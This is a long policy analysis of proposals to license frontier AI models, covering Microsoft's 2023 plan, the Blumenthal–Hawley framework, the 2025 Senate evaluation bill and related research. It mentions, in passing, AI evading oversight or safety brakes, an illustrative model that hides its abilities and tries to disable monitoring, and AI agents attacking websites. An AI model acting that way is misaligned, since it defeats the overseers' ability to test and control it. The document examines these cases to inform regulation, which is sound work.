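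A developer could bypass the licensed datacenters by training a large model on a network of idle computers, including people's laptops. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a report for Fortune on the day of the launch, noted that a startup named Together had proposed this approach. In 2023 it was probably not an immediate problem for licensing the largest models. Each server in the machine that Microsoft had built for OpenAI could exchange 400 gigabits of data per second with the rest, far more than any network of home laptops could manage.

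Microsoft also wanted to use the datacenter license to support "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies and city traffic. This purpose has little to do with frontier models. The government would decide which systems were risky enough to need the brakes. Developers would have to include a way to shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed datacenters, whose operators would have a separate way to intervene if the first brake failed.

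Microsoft considered the objection that an AI more capable than people could get around any brake. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that they could not evade human oversight. This reply covered only the models of early 2023. Microsoft seems to have recognized this, since it then cited the need to prepare for later models as its reason for regulating the most capable ones.

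The safety brake requirement would extend licensing to organizations that never train a large model. For example, a power company that used AI to run its grid might need a license for its own servers, and Microsoft wrote that such companies could qualify for one.

### One model from training run to release

Suppose Congress had enacted Microsoft's plan as written, and a well-funded startup wanted to train a model somewhat larger than GPT-4.

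The startup first has to find out whether the law covers its model. Its engineers know roughly how many operations the training will take, but the plan sets no threshold to compare that number with. If the regulator has already moved to a capability threshold, the engineers have to guess what the model will be able to do, without a list of the capabilities that would bring it under the law.

To be safe, the startup notifies the regulator. Microsoft did not specify how early the notice must come, what it must contain, or whether the startup has to wait for an answer. The startup then rents computers from a licensed datacenter, whose operator checks the startup's identity and reports the planned run. The plan does not specify how much computing must be reported or whether training can continue while the regulator investigates.

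Under Microsoft's plan, a model would reach its first checkpoint during training. Microsoft did not specify how many checkpoints there would be, when they would occur, or whether the regulator or the company would run them. The plan gave nobody explicit power to stop training at a checkpoint.

Testers inside and outside the company examine the finished model, but the plan does not specify which tests they run or who chooses the outside testers. Suppose they find that the model would help someone make a dangerous virus, but not much more than a good textbook would. The plan sets no passing standard, so the startup cannot tell whether it has failed. The regulator could refuse the license, allow the model with extra safeguards, or limit it to approved laboratories. Microsoft's idea of matching the release to the risk suggests one of the last two options, but includes no rule for choosing between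 them.

After applying, the startup pays for staff and computers while it waits. The plan sets no deadline for the regulator and provides no appeal if the regulator refuses a license, although general federal law would probably let the startup go to court. The length of the wait would depend heavily on the regulator's staff, and Microsoft proposed neither a budget nor a way to raise one. Its statement that agencies would need "funding, staff, and commitment" referred to existing agencies applying existing law.

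The plan would apparently forbid the open release of the weights of any model above the threshold, even by the startup after it gets its license. This may be the plan's largest practical consequence, but Microsoft did not discuss it. The chart allows deployment "for permitted uses" in a licensed datacenter, and nobody can restrict a published model to those uses or to such a datacenter. Kahn reached a similar conclusion from the know-your-customer duty, which the provider of a freely downloadable model could hardly meet. Microsoft mentioned open-source models only in its section on academic research, where it called the smaller ones important.

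Some months after a startup releases its licensed model, monitoring might show that users have found a way past the safeguards. Microsoft proposed no fine and did not say that the regulator could suspend or withdraw the license, though it may have meant to include that power when it endorsed Altman's proposal. It also did not say whether an improved version of the model would need a new license.

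| Design question | License for models | License for datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Highly capable models, by compute at first and by capability soon after; no figure or list | Datacenters that host those models, or AI systems that control critical infrastructure |
| Which activity? | Deployment, and possibly development | Running the datacenter |
| What must the applicant show? | Risk assessments and extensive tests, by insiders and outsiders | Cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture; possibly export-control compliance |
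| What counts as a pass? | Nothing | Technical standards, not yet written |
| Who decides, with what staff and money? | A new agency; nothing on staff or money | Apparently the same agency |
| What sanctions? | None | None |
| What deadlines and appeals? | None | None |
| Small developers and open release? | No license below the threshold; nothing on open release | Any operator that meets the standards could qualify, including a developer with its own computers |

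Some of these gaps matter little. Legislative staff routinely write deadlines, penalties and appeals into bills and can do so without Microsoft's help. Microsoft also called its proposals early ideas that needed more work. The missing threshold and pass mark are harder to excuse, because a few companies, including Microsoft, held much of the evidence for setting them. Microsoft promised to share its specialized knowledge with governments to help define the threshold, and the paper would have been a natural place to start.

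### Microsoft's own stake, and what the paper can prove

Microsoft would have been one of the first applicants for a datacenter license. It had built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI to develop its GPT models. The machine had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips and ranked among the five most powerful in the world when it opened in 2020. Once GPT-4 was on sale, it also ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. So Microsoft, a leading supplier of datacenters, was recommending that developers use only approved ones.

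Microsoft's paper said briefly that licensed datacenters would ensure developers had "several vendors from which to choose", that a developer could build and license its own, and that a license holder need not be a giant cloud company. It gave no argument for the first claim. A licensing rule does not create vendors, and it can shut some out. Many operators would meet modest standards, but few would meet standards that required security like that of the largest cloud companies. Microsoft did not write the standards, so it was unclear which kind it had in mind.

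The reporting duty also raises a difficulty when a developer that rents computers from Microsoft competes with it, because Microsoft would have to examine and report that developer's large training runs. Cloud companies already see some of this information, but the plan has no rule on how they may use it.

Critics soon warned of regulatory capture, and GeekWire remarked that few competitors could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft had working on responsible AI. Only a little more than a third of them did so full time. Microsoft could have asked for a model license alone, which would have put most of the burden on OpenAI and Google, but it volunteered its own datacenters for regulation as well. That counts somewhat in its favor, although it was very well placed to meet the requirements.

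The paper, which carries the name of Microsoft's president, shows that the company was willing to be known as a supporter of licensing and had worked out a plausible way to enforce it. The gaps in the paper are also informative, because Microsoft had time to fill them, but they do not prove bad faith. Microsoft may not have known where to set the threshold, or may have thought that a company should not choose it.

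The paper is much weaker evidence that Microsoft would have accepted an actual law. In it, Microsoft made three commitments on licensing: to share its knowledge, to support governments as they defined the requirements, and to support enforcement. It would be very hard to show that a company had broken any of these. A company that says it will "support" a licensing system can still oppose every bill that would create one, on the ground that the details are wrong. By contrast, anyone can check whether Microsoft kept its promise, elsewhere in the paper, to publish an annual report on its AI work.

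### The versions for other countries

Microsoft repeated the proposal abroad for the rest of the year, so the May paper was probably not just a favor to OpenAI after the hearing. In June, Smith told a London technology conference that a powerful model should probably pass a safety review and get a license before deployment, as aircraft and cars do, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. Later that month, at the research institute Chatham House, he called for national and international licensing, according to City AM's *'Get the companies under control!'*.

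Smith was more cautious in Brussels, where the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) asked for "new regulations" on highly capable models, whereas Microsoft had asked for regulations and licensing in its May paper. He instead proposed licensing as part of an international code, which the G7 countries would adopt voluntarily and then write into their own law. The change was probably tactical, because the EU was already negotiating a law without such a license, and demanding one might have delayed the law or annoyed the people writing it.

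An undated British edition also omits the model license from its main text but keeps it in the chart. This looks more like careless editing than a change of policy. The British text follows the European one closely, and even highlights a quotation about what Microsoft would do before the EU's AI Act took effect, although Britain had left the EU. Both editions keep the proposal for licensed datacenters for critical infrastructure.

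The editions for India and Japan repeat the full plan almost word for word. Microsoft's *Governing AI* for India replaces the American drug and aviation regulators with Indian ones, but still endorses Altman's appeal to the US Congress and supports "a new regulator" without making clear whether India should create one. Microsoft's *Governing AI* for Japan does the same. The two editions show that Microsoft continued to support the idea, but they fill none of the gaps in the original design.

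In July, when the White House was collecting safety promises from AI companies, Microsoft (2023) repeated in its own list that it would support licensing and know-your-customer rules. It added promises to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model of its own and to have outside experts test the model before release. These are close to conditions of the proposed license, and Microsoft would now follow them without one. But the frontier models it sold at the time came from OpenAI, and for those it promised only to refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available.

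In September, Smith (2023) testified to the Senate in support of the licensing regime in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. On 27 October, just before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, companies published their safety policies at the request of the British technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In its contribution, the last statement of the year, Microsoft supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for the development and deployment of frontier models.

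The same document shows that Microsoft had more to offer on the capability threshold than it had published in May. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021, which reviewed models before release and had reviewed GPT-4. They had "defined capability thresholds" that triggered a review. In May, Microsoft had written that setting a threshold for the license would need further research and discussion. A company can use a rough trigger for its own reviews that would be too vague for a law, and the companies may have settled on theirs after May. Still, a legislator drafting a capability threshold would have wanted to see those thresholds, and Microsoft disclosed only that they existed.

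## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the bill that followed

Blumenthal and Hawley, the senators most likely to draft such a threshold, had announced an outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, on 8 September 2023. The text on Blumenthal's Senate website is very short, and its licensing clause has five sentences, or about 120 words. On 12 September, Blumenthal told a hearing that he and Hawley had no pride of authorship and were circulating the outline for comment.

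### The licensing clause

The clause makes six points:

1. Two groups of companies would have to register with an independent oversight body. One group develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example. The other develops models used in high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example.
2. To get a license, a company would register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents.
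3. The body could audit companies that apply for a license.
4. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. Both senators had held that office.
5. It would monitor and report on the technology and its economic effects, including effects on jobs.
6. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit capture and the "revolving door" between a regulator and the industry it oversees.

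The conflict-of-interest rule addresses Hawley's objection at the May hearing that industries usually end up controlling their regulators. Such a rule can stop an official from going easy on a company that may soon offer them a job, but it does much less to help a regulator that has to rely on companies to explain the technology. Blumenthal had warned in May that an agency would fail without money and scientific expertise, and the clause provides neither.

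The clause also doesn't specify what a company would need a license to do, and it doesn't mention training, release or paid access. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" suggests that the company would hold the license, whatever models it had. The conditions concern the programs a company runs, not their results. If a developer's excellent testing program showed that its new model helps people make a nerve agent, the developer would still have met the condition. Nothing in the five sentences gives the oversight body the power to stop the release, although the senators probably meant it to have that power, since Blumenthal described the aim as preventing harm.

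### GPT-4 and facial recognition under one license

The senators' framework named GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Altman had told Hirono in May that he wanted the license for much more capable future systems, and OpenAI's June formula could have exempted GPT-4 as a model already shown to be safe. The voluntary safety commitments the White House had collected from companies in July also applied only to models more capable than GPT-4. The framework therefore set a lower threshold than OpenAI had asked for or the companies had just accepted.

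Facial recognition brings in a different kind of regulation, aimed at how a model is used. A face-matching model can be small and cheap. The danger comes from its use, for example when police arrest the wrong person or a government tracks people in public, rather than from the model designing a virus or copying itself to another computer. A rule for such uses resembles the precision regulation that IBM had proposed in May as an alternative to licensing the technology. The senators combined the two approaches and put the duty on the developer in both cases.

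As a result, the number of license holders could grow from a handful of frontier developers to many firms, depending on the meaning of "high-risk," which the framework doesn't define. The regulator would also need two sets of tests and two kinds of expertise. And a developer might need a license because of what its customers do. For example, a company that publishes a general image-matching model could come under the law when a police department adopts it.

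The framework's breadth was a political advantage because senators worried about discrimination or surveillance and senators worried about runaway AI could both support it without sharing each other's concerns. But the two groups would eventually have had to agree on what the regulator should do first with a limited staff.

### Liability, exports, transparency and consumers

The framework's other four parts cover subjects that a licensing law could leave out. The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI, and would directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. Hawley had asked in May why Congress should not simply let people sue. The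 framework included that right along with the regulator Blumenthal wanted, which may explain why both senators backed it.

The framework's national security part called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. Applied literally to models, this would conflict with open release, which lets anyone in those countries download the weights, but the senators did not mention the conflict.

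On transparency, developers would tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

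The consumer part would give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and strictly limit generative AI involving children. It would also require "safety brakes" for AI in consequential situations. As examples, the senators listed notice that AI is making a decision about someone and a right to have a human review that decision. Microsoft had used the term in May for a way to shut down a system that runs a power grid.

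### The hearing of 12 September

Blumenthal and Hawley sought views on the framework from three witnesses: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Smith's endorsement is the warmest. He asked Congress to require licenses "for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios" and to create an independent agency with real oversight. He compared the license to a driver's license, which fits a system that licenses companies, since a licensed driver can take out any car. But he then described a stricter system, in which each model or application would need clearance before release.

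Blumenthal asked Smith whether the license and the oversight body would be sufficient, and what powers the body would need. Smith said licensing was indispensable for some high-risk cases but could not address every harm, so existing regulators would still have work to do, as Microsoft had written in May. He did not say what powers the body would need.

Smith's qualifications appear mostly in his written testimony. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" but added that many "hugely important details" remained, including the effect on open-source models, which Microsoft had not discussed in connection with licensing in its May paper. He asked Congress to *consider* licensing a "discrete class" of highly capable models. He also wanted a separate license for datacenters, which the senators had left out, and an international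 arrangement under which a model evaluated as safe in one country would qualify in another, as aircraft do.

In the same testimony, Smith wrote that most existing models do narrow tasks, such as translating text or recognizing patterns in images, and need no new legislation. Facial recognition is one of these tasks. His statement is consistent with his support for licensing high-risk uses if the license is required of the organization that uses facial recognition and not of the model's developer. But the framework put the requirement on developers. Microsoft was apparently endorsing the clause as written for general-purpose models, and a different version of it for high-risk uses.

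Hawley also wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, then 13, and to verify users' ages properly. Smith would not commit to a new age, arguing that the tool could help an eighth grader learn algebra. When Hawley objected that this amounted to asking parents for their trust, Smith replied that he was not asking for it, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith's argument about algebra was reasonable, but his appeal to licensing did not answer Hawley's request for a commitment that day.

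Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", with lighter rules elsewhere. He dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction and had little interest in licensing models to prevent it. He thought people could keep control by putting a human between the AI's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary of the hearing, adds that he did not want developers to release frontier models before they were safe and reliable. Dally also said that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. If that was right, Microsoft's plan to enforce model licenses through datacenters would work only in the United States, and export controls would mainly send customers to foreign suppliers. His company, NVIDIA, sold AI chips and so had an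 obvious interest in that conclusion.

Hartzog was the witness most skeptical of procedural rules. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but only "half measures", because companies turn them into box-checking exercises that leave a harmful business model intact. The framework's conditions for a license are largely procedures of this type. He praised the senators for using many different tools, but wanted Congress to impose duties of loyalty and care on AI companies, regulate how they design their systems, and ban some practices outright. He thought some technologies could never be safe, including facial recognition, which is one of the framework's two examples of AI that would need a license. On that view a license is the wrong tool for facial recognition, because it would permit the activity once the company had met the procedural requirements.

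Kennedy, whose questions in May had prompted Altman's three-point plan, doubted that Congress was ready. He said most senators knew little more than that AI might make life better if it did not make life worse first. They were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if it had been designed on purpose, and he expected small steps. His own first step was a bill with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, to ensure that consumers know when content comes from an AI system and who owns the system.

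### The gaps that supporters wanted filled

Two organizations friendly to the framework identified much the same gap. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, wrote that the government would have to define the main elements of safety, responsibility and harm before it could license anyone. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. A record of past incidents helps classify harms that have already happened, such as wrongful arrests. It is much less useful for a model that may do something no earlier model could, and that possibility was the usual reason for licensing frontier models.

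In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, strongly supported licensing but asked for specific criteria in the legislative text. The group wanted the oversight body to be able to adjust the thresholds to account for more efficient training methods as well as the raw number of operations. It also wanted the body to examine a developer's safeguards, information security and tests for dangerous capabilities. A fast-track form would exempt models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection and self-driving vehicles, though many people would call a self-driving car a high-risk use. The group summarized the licensing clause using only the GPT-4 example, so it was probably supporting a narrower license than the senators had described.

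### The promised bill

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023. Some parts of the framework became bills that year. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two other senators in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI content in elections. These parts were easier to draft because a court can apply a liability rule or a prohibition without a new agency.

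Licensing moved more slowly. On 24 October, the Center for AI Policy was still describing what the legislative text should contain. Warren and Graham had included a license in a July bill, before the framework came out, but it applied to dominant platforms. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, senators proposed a bill in November with risk assessments and certification for AI, but it is now defunct. Neither bill would have carried out the framework's licensing clause.

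On 29 September 2025, 21 months after Blumenthal's target date, Hawley introduced a bill on frontier models, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted that President Trump was by then moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on AI safety.

### What the 2025 bill requires

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. It omits the framework's coverage of high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as well as its independent body, right to sue and conflict-of-interest rules. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

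The bill would require developers to "participate in the program" and to give the department whatever it requests to carry the program out, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Deployment means selling the system, releasing it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes open-source release. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

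The department would test systems for their likelihood of causing an "adverse AI incident", using classified tests and teams of skilled attackers, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The plan must recommend "licensing requirements", among other things. The program must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seems likely.

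The bill makes evaluation mandatory and bans release by any developer who refuses it. A licensing requirement would also let the department reject a model from a developer who cooperates. Suppose a company gives the department its new model, and the testers report that the model hides its abilities and tries to disable monitoring. Because the company has participated and supplied what the department asked for, the bill allows it to put the model on sale the next day.

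The department might get more power than this because the bill does not define participation or set a deadline for the tests. If an official decided that a developer had not participated until the tests were finished, a slow evaluation could hold up a release indefinitely. A court might reject that reading, because the bill requires the program to "offer" testing and never makes approval a condition of release. An independent blog's *Review* (2025) concluded that the department would get no formal regulatory authority, but that the duty to provide information and the penalty would together create a de facto regulatory scheme, which would certainly grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. Supporters emphasized the ban. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie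 wrote that developers could not deploy new models until they met the bill's requirements.

The definitions would need work before anyone could use them in a license. A "loss-of-control scenario", one type of adverse incident, includes any case in which a system goes against its designers' instructions or operates outside its intended scope, which every chatbot sometimes does. Another type is a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory can observe before release. Broad definitions do little harm when they only lead to a report, but no model could pass a licensing test based on these.

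| Design question | Framework, September 2023 | Bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition; no threshold | Systems above 10^26 training operations |
| Which activity? | Development, with no step specified | Any release outside the developer's custody |
| What must the applicant show? | Information about its models, and four safety programs | Participation in testing; code, data, weights and other details on request |
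| What counts as a pass? | Nothing on test results | No pass mark; a bad result does not block release |
| Who decides, with what staff and money? | A new independent body with conflict-of-interest rules; nothing on staff or money | The Energy Department, without new funding |
| What sanctions? | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits; no stated penalty or power to revoke | At least $1 million a day |
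| What deadlines and appeals? | None | Deadlines for the program and the plan, none for testing; no appeals |
| Small developers and open release? | Nothing | No duties below the threshold; open release counts as deployment |

The outline shows that Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, were willing to publicly support a federal license for AI, which is further than either had gone at the May hearing. But it was vague enough that supporters such as Smith and the Center for AI Policy could praise the same clause while having different licenses in mind.

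A bill is better evidence than a framework of what its sponsors have decided, because its wording could become legally binding. Using this bill, but not the framework, a company's lawyers can work out whether a planned model is covered, what the company must hand over, and roughly what the penalty for refusing would be. The bill's choices can also be criticized in detail. For example, the department could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the resolution became law. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer operations, the bill would not cover those models until a new definition took effect.

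Neither the framework nor the bill sets a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release. In 2025, two years after proposing a license, the senators assigned that problem to the Energy Department and left licensing for the government to recommend later. This may have been prudent, since the bill's stated purpose is to base regulation on test data, and a modest bill also had better prospects under Trump.

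### The bill in late 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Their letter cited attacks by groups of AI agents on public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley made a milder case in public. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump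 called the danger a hoax.

The bill also had competition within its own committee. The chairman, Ted Cruz, was working with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on a draft that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reported. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacks this power to block a release, although the negotiators on the Cruz draft had not settled how far the power would extend or published a text. By 29 September, it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

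Other proposals followed. Hawley returned to liability, introducing a bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

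## What researchers worked out about how a license could operate

Researchers had been working since at least mid-2023 on the problem that the senators later assigned to the Energy Department. In July of that year, Anderljung and colleagues published a general case for regulating frontier models. Several of them worked for the companies then asking for licenses. A year later, *Certified Safe* described an approval procedure in enough detail that a reader could follow a single model through it. Together, the two papers show how much of the missing design researchers could have supplied in 2023 and how much was still unknown.

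### The July 2023 paper and its authors

The July paper has 24 authors. Four gave OpenAI as an affiliation: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. A fifth, Yonadav Shavit, contributed while a contractor for the company. Leung and O'Keefe were two of the three main contributors credited with both research and writing. Two authors worked at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker worked at Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer. Most of the others came from universities and policy institutes.

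According to a note on the first page, an author may not agree with every claim, and listing an author's employer does not mean the employer endorses the paper. The paper is therefore good evidence of what some OpenAI and Microsoft staff knew, but not of either company's policy.

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems. First, a developer may not know what its model can do, because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users discover others after release. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail, because people keep finding ways around them. Third, a dangerous model can spread through theft, open release or imitation, and other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years.

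These problems add to the case against relying on IBM's precision regulation. Rules for banks and hospitals do little to stop a criminal who obtains a general-purpose model and uses an ability its developer overlooked.

The group considered several ways to enforce safety standards. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily, though the group doubted this would be enough. An authority could fine developers that broke the rules, or publish their names. The strictest option was licensing, which the group divided into a license to deploy a model and a license to develop one.

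For a deployment license, a developer would show that its finished model met the safety standards, and would have to keep meeting them. The group sketched four levels of risk to guide the decision:

- If tests and other evidence make severe harm extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer limits who can get the weights and monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
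- If some uses are severely dangerous but others are safe, the developer adds strong safeguards, such as checks on customers and bans on certain applications.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model and considers deleting it.

In its May plan, Microsoft had also wanted to match how a model is released to the risk it poses, but it had not defined levels like these. The group's example for the third level is an assistant that helps design vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape those vaccines.

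The conditions of a development license would apply to the developer, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. The company might need good security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run. The group pointed to American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

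This division could reconcile Altman's answers to Kennedy, about tests before deployment, and to Hawley, about standards before training.

Later events have strengthened the case for licensing models before release. Anthropic's best publicly released model in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. An unreleased model scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic was already using this model internally, but a license required only for public release would not have applied to it.

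Anderljung and colleagues also warned against licensing too early. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. Licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to their risks, since no model on the market appeared to have the dangerous capabilities that concerned them, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. On this view, Altman was right to want existing products exempt, and Blumenthal and Hawley set their threshold too low when they named GPT-4 in their framework two months later.

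The paper's appendix is the best evidence of what OpenAI's staff understood about which models a license would cover. It examines nearly the same rule that OpenAI had suggested in its June comment to the NTIA, which would require a license for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. One weakness is that a new model can use less computing power and a smaller dataset than a safe one and still be more dangerous, because its developer found a better algorithm or better data. To judge whether such differences matter, a regulator would need information that is commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

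The two documents appeared within weeks of each other. OpenAI's staff had evidently thought more carefully about what a license should cover than Altman's improvised answers to Ossoff suggest, but they had not solved the problem, and the paper takes no position on which agency should be in charge. Altman and Microsoft could have borrowed the four levels of risk, or the conditions for a development license, from people in their own companies, but those people had no finished threshold to offer.

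### An approval procedure in five phases

*Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department, with authority over any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. The agency could also regulate a model slightly below that figure, or one with an unusual design. At the end of each phase, the agency would decide whether the developer could continue.

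| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses its plans informally and reports how much computing it expects to use | Whether the procedure covers the model |
| Before training | Applies for permission to train | Whether training can start, on what schedule and in which datacenters |
| Training | Tests intermediate versions and plans experiments for the finished model | Which requirements the model must meet before release |
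| Showing compliance | Carries out the experiments | Whether the results are good enough, and on what conditions the developer can release the model |
| After deployment | Maintains the required safety and security measures | Whether new evidence calls for further action, including a recall |

The application to train is the most fully developed part. It would have to describe the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures, and the security of every datacenter involved. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and the applicant would also have to predict, within a stated margin, how each copy will score on standard tests. The agency would examine the reasoning behind these predictions and set the precautions accordingly.

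A developer would have good reason to predict its model's abilities accurately. If it predicted too much ability, it would pay for unnecessary precautions, and if it predicted too little, the agency might pause the training or examine it more closely. These forecasts partly solve the problem of judging a model that does not yet exist, because the agency can assess the forecast and then check it as training proceeds. But standard tests mostly measure general ability, and the paper acknowledges that the forecasting methods may miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly.

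The agency would write the requirements for release while the model was still in training, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Kennedy had asked Altman for a list of tests that every model must pass. Under this procedure, each model would have its own list. Separate lists are easier to keep up to date, but they leave a developer less certain of the rules when it decides to invest. A board of officials and independent experts would decide at each stage.

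The 2023 proposals lack many of these details. Under this procedure, a developer has to wait for an answer before training, and the agency can act on a bad result at a checkpoint. Microsoft had left both points open. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for a company to maintain a testing program, whereas this procedure checks whether a particular model's results meet particular requirements.

None of this depended on discoveries made after 2023. The aviation process was decades old, and developers already saved and tested intermediate versions of their models. A company or a Senate office could have written something similar in a few months.

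The harder question is whether the procedure would work. *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation particularly promising for frontier AI but identifies five main obstacles:

1. A developer could use a model without permission, for example inside the company.
2. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release.
3. Nobody has reliable experiments to test each requirement.
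4. A compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models, which would add to the agency's work.
5. The process could slow American developers down.

The second and third obstacles concern the central purpose of the license, because an agency's approval would mean little if it could not say what a safe model is or test for one. The paper is sympathetic to licensing and was published more than a year after Altman's testimony, but it still did not find the necessary methods ready. It therefore urges immediate work on better tests, the conditions for release, and ways to track computing power, so that approval regulation can be effective later.

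The paper's optimism also rests largely on aviation's safety record. American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record followed decades in which regulators learned from accidents. An AI agency would start without that experience, which is a good reason for the paper's suggestion that the first version might require approval only before release and add approval before training later.

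### The threshold problem in numbers

*Certified Safe* took its figure of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested the same figure as an example in July 2023. They thought it was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model, and estimated that this much computing would cost about $100 million or more. The figure therefore marked a point just beyond existing models, though no test had shown that danger began there.

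GPT-4 is the obvious model to check against it. The research organization Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4:

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26 = 0.21

GPT-4, the one general-purpose model that Blumenthal and Hawley named in their framework, took about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train. A license set at that threshold would have missed it and every other model trained by the summer of 2024. This would have suited OpenAI, which did not want a license for existing models. Supporters could also call this a success, because the threshold was meant for more dangerous future models.

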